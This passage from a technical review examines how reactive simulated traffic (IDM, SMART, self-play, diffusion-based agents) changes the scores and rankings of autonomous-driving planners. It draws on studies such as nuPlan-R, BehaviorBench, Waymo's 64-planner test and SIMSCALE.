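The drivers adapted strongly to the automated car, but they did not always take the gap it left. The car that always yielded still went first in about a quarter of its trials. In one layout where the automated car went first, drivers braked as the two more accommodating versions came close, but accelerated when the car never yielded, apparently because they expected it to clear the junction quickly.

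The study included no sim agents, but its results could serve as a test for them. An agent placed at the same junctions should go first about as often as the participants did with each version of the automated car. An agent that always gave way would fail because it would almost never go first, however few collisions it had. The participants were all based in New York City and had an average age of 27.5, so their percentages may not apply to other drivers.

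People's reaction times also depend on how a conflict develops. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of human behaviour in traffic, describes a comparison with real near misses in which a model with a fixed reaction time braked later than human drivers. The review favours evidence accumulation models, which add up signs of danger over time and trigger a response when the total reaches a threshold. A car that closes in suddenly therefore produces a faster response than one that slows gradually. A sim agent that replans every half-second can react too late to a sudden danger, or too early to one that a person would take longer to notice.

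*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) uses this mechanism to model when drivers brake or swerve. The team, from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, set the model's parameters using human data on a braking lead car and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. With the same parameters, the model also reproduced how people in a separate simulator study responded to a car that failed to yield at a junction. The team warns that driving data contains few such emergencies for models to learn from. Its own model covers only these three situations, in which the other car doesn't react, so it can't yet replace a whole scene of sim agents. It could still provide the human baseline that ReactSim-Bench lacks for similar conflicts.

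A more demanding test would let people and models drive together. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) links two driving simulators so that a person in one lane meets a car cutting in from another. Either a person or a driver model can control that car, and 92 people took part in a related video study. Such experiments are slow and expensive. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) also cautions that people may behave differently in a simulator, even a realistic one, than on the road.

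## Does reactive traffic change the verdict on a driving system?

Sim agents exist to test and train planners, so the practical question is whether better traffic leads engineers to different conclusions. Peng and colleagues point out that a simulator can be used for selection, which means choosing the best of several planners, or for evaluation, which means estimating a figure such as one planner's crash rate. Traffic that lowers every planner's score by ten points changes the estimates but not the choice, while a bias towards one type of planner can lead a company to release the wrong software.

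### Replacing IDM with SMART

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) added SMART to nuPlan as an alternative to replayed and IDM traffic. They trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes and tested 13 planners in IDM and SMART traffic. They also replayed the ego's original human-driven path for reference. The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, time to collision and comfort. It drops to zero if the ego causes a collision or leaves the road.

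The table covers eight of the planners on 1,090 mostly routine scenes and 280 hard ones. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that tries several speeds along its lane and picks the best. CaRL was trained with reinforcement learning in IDM traffic.

| Planner | Type | Routine, IDM | Routine, SMART | Hard, IDM | Hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
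| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| GameFormer | Imitation and rules | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| IDM as planner | Rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| Replayed human | – | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

Across all 13 planners, scores fell by an average of 3.9 points on the routine scenes and 3.7 on the hard ones. Scores for time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions got worse, while those for obeying speed limits and staying on the road changed little. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this to the way IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early.

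The order of the 13 planners hardly changed. In the published scores, which are rounded to whole points, one of the 78 pairs of planners swapped places on the routine scenes and two did on the hard ones. CaRL had tied for first on the routine scenes and now led by one point. Its 8-point lead on the hard scenes is less impressive than it looks, because the set consists of the scenes on which PDM-Closed, now second, had done worst.

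Hagedorn and colleagues also conclude that imitation planners deteriorate on routine scenes and rule-based planners on hard ones. Imitation planners lost an average of 5.2 points on the routine scenes and 2.8 on the hard ones, while rule-based planners lost 2.0 and 4.5. But the rule-based group has only two planners, and one of them, PDM-Closed, lost less on the hard scenes than on the routine ones. The rule-based half of the trend therefore comes entirely from the other, the IDM planner.

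### Does a lower score mean a more accurate one?

Hagedorn and colleagues write that IDM traffic "overestimates planning performance". Showing this would require knowing how well the planners drive among people, which nobody has measured. Their evidence is that SMART imitates human traffic better than IDM does. SMART scored 0.76 for realism on WOSAC, against 0.62 for IDM, and stayed within 0.75 metres of the nuPlan logs on average, against 9.6 metres for IDM.

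The replayed human path scored 94 among replayed cars, 80 among IDM cars and 76 among SMART cars, although the driving was the same each time. A path that cannot react therefore lost about as many points as the average planner did. The drop shows that SMART traffic is harder to drive in, but not how much of the difficulty comes from human-like assertiveness and how much from SMART's own mistakes. On ReactSim-Bench, for example, SMART's vehicles exceeded the acceleration limit in about a tenth of steps.

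SMART also always chose its most probable token in these tests, which makes results repeatable but gives each scene only one version of every driver. Planners were therefore not tested against less likely behaviour, such as a driver refusing to let them in.

Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that part of the decline comes from the scoring. As traffic becomes more reactive, following the recorded path makes less sense for the ego, so any measure tied to that path falls however well the planner drives. This effect can explain only a small part of the result, because progress is the only one of the four measures that fell most that could plausibly depend on the recorded drive.

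### Lane changes

IDM cars can also make a planner look worse than it is, because they don't make room for a car in the next lane or predict that it will move over. In lane changes and at the start of turns, scores fell less under SMART or rose. The IDM planner, which has the same limitation, scored up to 12% higher under SMART in some types of scene.

In a test on 30 staged lane changes, six of the 13 planners did better among SMART cars than among IDM cars when traffic was light. In dense traffic, most did much worse, and the ranking changed. PlanTF fell from first to fourth as its score dropped from 74 to 42, and DTPP fell from second to ninth (73 to 24). Two learned planners dropped from 61 to zero. The simple IDM planner rose from fourth to first even though its score fell by 10 points.

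Hagedorn and colleagues explain that gaps in dense traffic are often too small for a lane change, so a rule-based planner that stays in its lane avoids trouble. Each density has only ten scenes, so one scene can move a planner's score by ten points. That is too little to explain the drops of 61 points, but enough to make the exact ranking of the planners unreliable.

### Do learned planners benefit?

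*nuPlan-R* replaces IDM with a diffusion model that gives each future moment its own noise level. This lets the simulator insert the ego's actual movements as they happen while the model adapts the rest. The simulator uses distance, relative speed and difference in heading to pick the cars most likely to interact with the ego. Only those cars react, and all others replay the log.

The table shows how this traffic compared with the alternatives when Diffusion Planner drove the ego. The new traffic builds on Nexus.

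| Traffic | Mismatch in time to collision (×10⁻²) | Variety of paths | Collisions with the ego | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 0.988 | 1.53% | 4.36% |
| IDM | 6.15 | 0.841 | 2.33% | 0% |
| Nexus | 1.80 | 0.975 | 1.75% | 5.53% |
| nuPlan-R | 1.49 | 0.987 | 1.45% | 4.79% |

IDM cars rarely hit one another, but they hit the ego more often than any other traffic in this table does. nuPlan-R's improvement over Nexus is harder to interpret. Cars that replay the log match it exactly, so letting fewer cars react could by itself improve the realism figures.

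The team reran rule-based, learned and hybrid planners in the new traffic and concluded that it shows the advantages of learned planners more clearly. Hagedorn and colleagues' results support this conclusion in hard scenes, where imitation planners lost the fewest points, but not in routine ones, where they lost the most. Learned planners could also benefit from familiarity, because a planner trained on nuPlan logs has learned how nuPlan's drivers behave, and traffic trained on the same logs behaves similarly.

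### Waymo's test with 64 planners

Peng and colleagues tried to measure directly whether testing planners against sim agents ranks them correctly. They built 64 planners from one simple design. At each step, a planner scores between 9 and 81 possible movements for collisions, leaving the road, leaving the route and progress. Each movement holds one steering angle and one acceleration for 6 to 16 steps, and the planner carries out the first step of the best one. Planners that score too few movements or look too few steps ahead drive badly, so the set covers a wide range of quality.

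Each planner drove through the WOMD test scenes in several kinds of traffic. The team compared the resulting rankings by Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between planner $i$'s ranks in two kinds of traffic, and there are $n$ planners with no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The team treated the ranking from log replay as the correct one. The typical shift in the table is the root mean square of $d_i$, calculated from the published correlations.

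| Sim agents | Rank correlation with log replay | Typical shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, imitation only | 0.859 | 9.8 places |
| Small model, plus reinforcement learning | 0.865 | 9.6 places |
| Large model, imitation only | 0.845 | 10.3 places |
| Large model, plus reinforcement learning | 0.866 | 9.6 places |

Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes sim agents better for evaluating planners. The improvement is less than one place out of 64, and they give no margin of error.

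Treating log replay results as correct is a more serious problem. The test counts every collision against the planner, even when a replayed car hits it from behind. Traffic that reacted exactly as people do would avoid those crashes, so its results would differ from those of log replay. Fine-tuning also rewarded agents for staying near the log, which could raise the correlation without improving the ranking.

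The four sim agent models agreed much more with one another (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96) than with log replay. Their estimates of a planner's total reward differed from one another by 0.4 to 1.0 on average, but from log replay's by about 10. We would expect this gap if all four models react to the ego and replayed cars do not. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true ranking available, and chose log replay as the most neutral option.

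### SPACeR's opposite reading

Chang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with SPACeR, their anchored self-play agents, and interpreted the result the opposite way. They tested 38 planners: 18 self-play policies, 10 IDM planners and 10 that generate smooth candidate paths and choose the best one. They gave each planner a composite score in each of three kinds of traffic: replayed cars, CAT-K agents and SPACeR agents. Scores with SPACeR agents correlated less with log-replay scores than scores with CAT-K agents did, especially for collisions. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that SPACeR agents are more reactive and penalise unsafe planners more realistically.

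The same result would count against SPACeR by Peng and colleagues' standard. Both standards fail at the extremes. Log replay would get the top score on Waymo's test because it agrees perfectly with itself, and traffic that moved at random would look highly reactive by Peng and colleagues' standard because its correlation would be very low.

Better reactions would indeed lower the correlation, but so would at least three other things:

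- **Noise.** Suppose scores in human-like traffic had a correlation of 0.90 with log replay. Adding random error with a quarter of the variance of the scores themselves would reduce it to $0.90/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.80.
- **Over-yielding.** Suppose a pushy planner collides in 12% of replayed scenes and a patient one in 4%. If all the other cars jump out of the way, both may collide in 1%, and chance then decides which ranks higher.
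- **Distance from the log.** SPACeR's agents stray further from the log than CAT-K's, so the ego meets different situations even when no car has reacted to it.

Noise is the least likely of the three explanations. CAT-K's agents collide with each other more often, which should make its scores noisier, yet its correlation was higher. The other two explanations are still possible.

Changes in the planners' rankings could show whether the simulated traffic reacts sensibly or always gives way. The planners tested include one with its collision check switched off, and the appendix describes self-play policies that were rewarded for colliding or leaving the road. If traffic reacts sensibly, these reckless planners should still rank near the bottom, while careful planners that were hit from behind by replayed cars should move up. If traffic always gives way, the reckless planners would move up too.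 Chang and colleagues illustrate their interpretation with example scenes, but a correlation coefficient cannot show which planners moved up or down.

### BehaviorBench: the same planner in eight kinds of traffic

A planner can also adapt to the traffic it trained with. Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to test for this. It has 1,000 random WOMD scenes and 1,000 interactive ones, chosen for crossing paths, near misses, sharp changes of speed or direction, and crowding. The score is zero unless the ego reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision. A successful drive earns up to 100 points for lane alignment, centring and comfort.

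The self-play planner trained for $10^{11}$ steps, or about 300 years of driving, with a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. SMART served both as traffic and as a planner. The hybrid uses PDM-Closed unless all 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals fail, in which case it tries out the self-play policy's eight most likely actions. The table gives scores on the interactive scenes.

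| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM | SMART | Replayed humans | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 21 | 15 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| PDM-Closed | 29 | 24 | 30 | 21 | 8 |
| SMART | 34 | 28 | 37 | 38 | 10 |
| Self-play | 59 | 45 | 47 | 37 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 74 | 57 | 63 | 52 | 39 |

The self-play planner scored 59 among copies of its training partners, 45 among IDM cars and 37 among replayed humans. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its partners, but the scores could also mean that self-play traffic is easier. Every planner scored higher in self-play traffic than among IDM cars, the IDM planner by 36% and the self-play planner by 32%.

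Collision rates are stronger evidence. The table below shows how often each planner caused a collision on the same scenes. The figures for the self-play planner and the hybrid appear to come from only one of three training runs.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | SMART | IDM | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| PDM-Closed | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| SMART | 3.5% | 4.3% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
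| Self-play | 0.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 11.5% |

Moving from self-play traffic to SMART traffic made little difference to the IDM, PDM-Closed and SMART planners, but the self-play planner caused nine times as many collisions, and the hybrid, which contains the same policy, caused about eight times as many. Self-play traffic is therefore much safer only for a planner that shares its conventions.

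The 21.2% among replayed humans arises both because the planner expects other drivers to yield where people did not and because replayed cars cannot react. Replay instead helps the SMART planner, which gets its best score there. That planner tends to drive where the recorded human drove, and replayed traffic leaves room there.

More training did not steadily reduce the planner's at-fault collisions among IDM cars. Distelzweig and colleagues tested checkpoints throughout training and found that the at-fault collision rate was near zero when the planner drove among copies of itself and about ten times higher among IDM cars. A second planner, whose reward also included terms for comfort and lane position, had an even wider gap between the two settings. Neither planner used reward conditioning, which the researchers regard as an effective remedy at GIGAFLOW's scale, though one that takes a lot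 of compute.

### When the traffic decides the winner

On the random scenes, the choice of traffic determined whether PDM-Closed or the self-play planner scored higher. PDM-Closed led by 2 to 6 points with IDM cars, SMART cars, replayed humans or even the self-play planner's own partners as traffic. The self-play planner led by 2 to 5 points in aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, all generated by one reward-conditioned policy.

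Replacing IDM traffic with SMART traffic lowered all five planners' scores by 1 to 3 points on the random scenes but raised all five on the interactive scenes. The SMART planner gained the most on the interactive scenes, which supports the idea that imitation planners benefit from imitation traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues likewise found that scores fell in general but rose in lane changes and turns. Whether IDM makes planners look too good therefore depends on how many of the test scenes require cars to negotiate.

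Which of these verdicts to trust depends on how closely the traffic behaves like human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues scored each kind of traffic on the 2024 version of the realism metric. These figures are for the interactive scenes.

| Traffic | Realism score | Kinematic score | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, simple reward | 0.64 | 0.18 | 3.7 m |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 7.4 m |
| Aggressive | 0.68 | 0.33 | 5.4 m |
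| Normal | 0.69 | 0.31 | 6.0 m |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 0.26 | 14.1 m |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 1.7 m |
| Logs | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 m |

The agents with richer rewards scored 0.04 to 0.05 higher than simple self-play and slightly higher than IDM, but well below SMART. Of the three styles, the aggressive one had the most human-like speeds and accelerations, because its target speed is nearest to the average in WOMD. The comparison probably understates all three styles, because the scoring metric favours variety. Their minADE equals their ADE, which implies that all 32 rollouts of a scene were identical.

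Simulated traffic with a realism score of 0.68 can still behave in ways that would ruin a test. In one scene, a cautious car waits at the entrance to a junction until the simulation ends, although the recorded driver went straight in. In another, a waiting car reverses to make room for an aggressive one. A planner stuck behind a car that keeps waiting cannot reach its goal and scores zero. This helps to explain why the IDM planner scored 5 in cautious traffic. A team might wrongly conclude from such a score that its planner was too timid.

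BehaviorBench also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, and it removes cars once they reach their goals. Real drivers settle many of these encounters using rules that the simulated cars don't have.

### Reactive traffic in training

If planners adapt to the traffic they train with, the choice of traffic matters in training as well as in testing. In the dense lane changes, CaRL scored 66 among IDM cars like those it had trained with and 29 among SMART cars. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training CaRL directly against SMART, but have not yet done so.

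In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) compared reactive and non-reactive traffic as sources of training data for planners that drive from camera images. Their program moves the ego vehicle off its recorded path, for example towards the edge of its lane or close to another car. It then simulates what happens next, renders the camera views and discards unusable results. The planner in this comparison scores a fixed set of candidate paths. It learns from rewards for safe and efficient driving in all scenes, and also from the human driver's actions in real ones.

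The table gives scores out of 100 on a benchmark of difficult scenes, for two sizes of image network.

| Simulated training data | Samples | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Non-reactive, two rounds | 141,000 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| Reactive, two rounds | 120,000 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| Reactive, three rounds | 167,000 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

After two rounds of data generation, the smaller network scored 0.7 points higher with reactive traffic than with non-reactive traffic, and the larger network scored 1.1 points higher, even though reactive traffic supplied 15% fewer samples. Most of the improvement came from adding simulated scenes, which raised the scores by 5.4 and 3.7 points even when the other cars did not react to the ego vehicle. Tian and colleagues report no repeated training runs for this comparison, so the size of the advantage from reactive traffic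 is uncertain, although it appeared with both networks.

The benchmark uses reactive traffic, so some of the gain may come from training and testing under similar conditions. The reactive cars in the training data were also IDM cars, which do not react to an ego vehicle drifting towards their lane. Learned agents could react to that drift, but the planner could also learn their mistakes.
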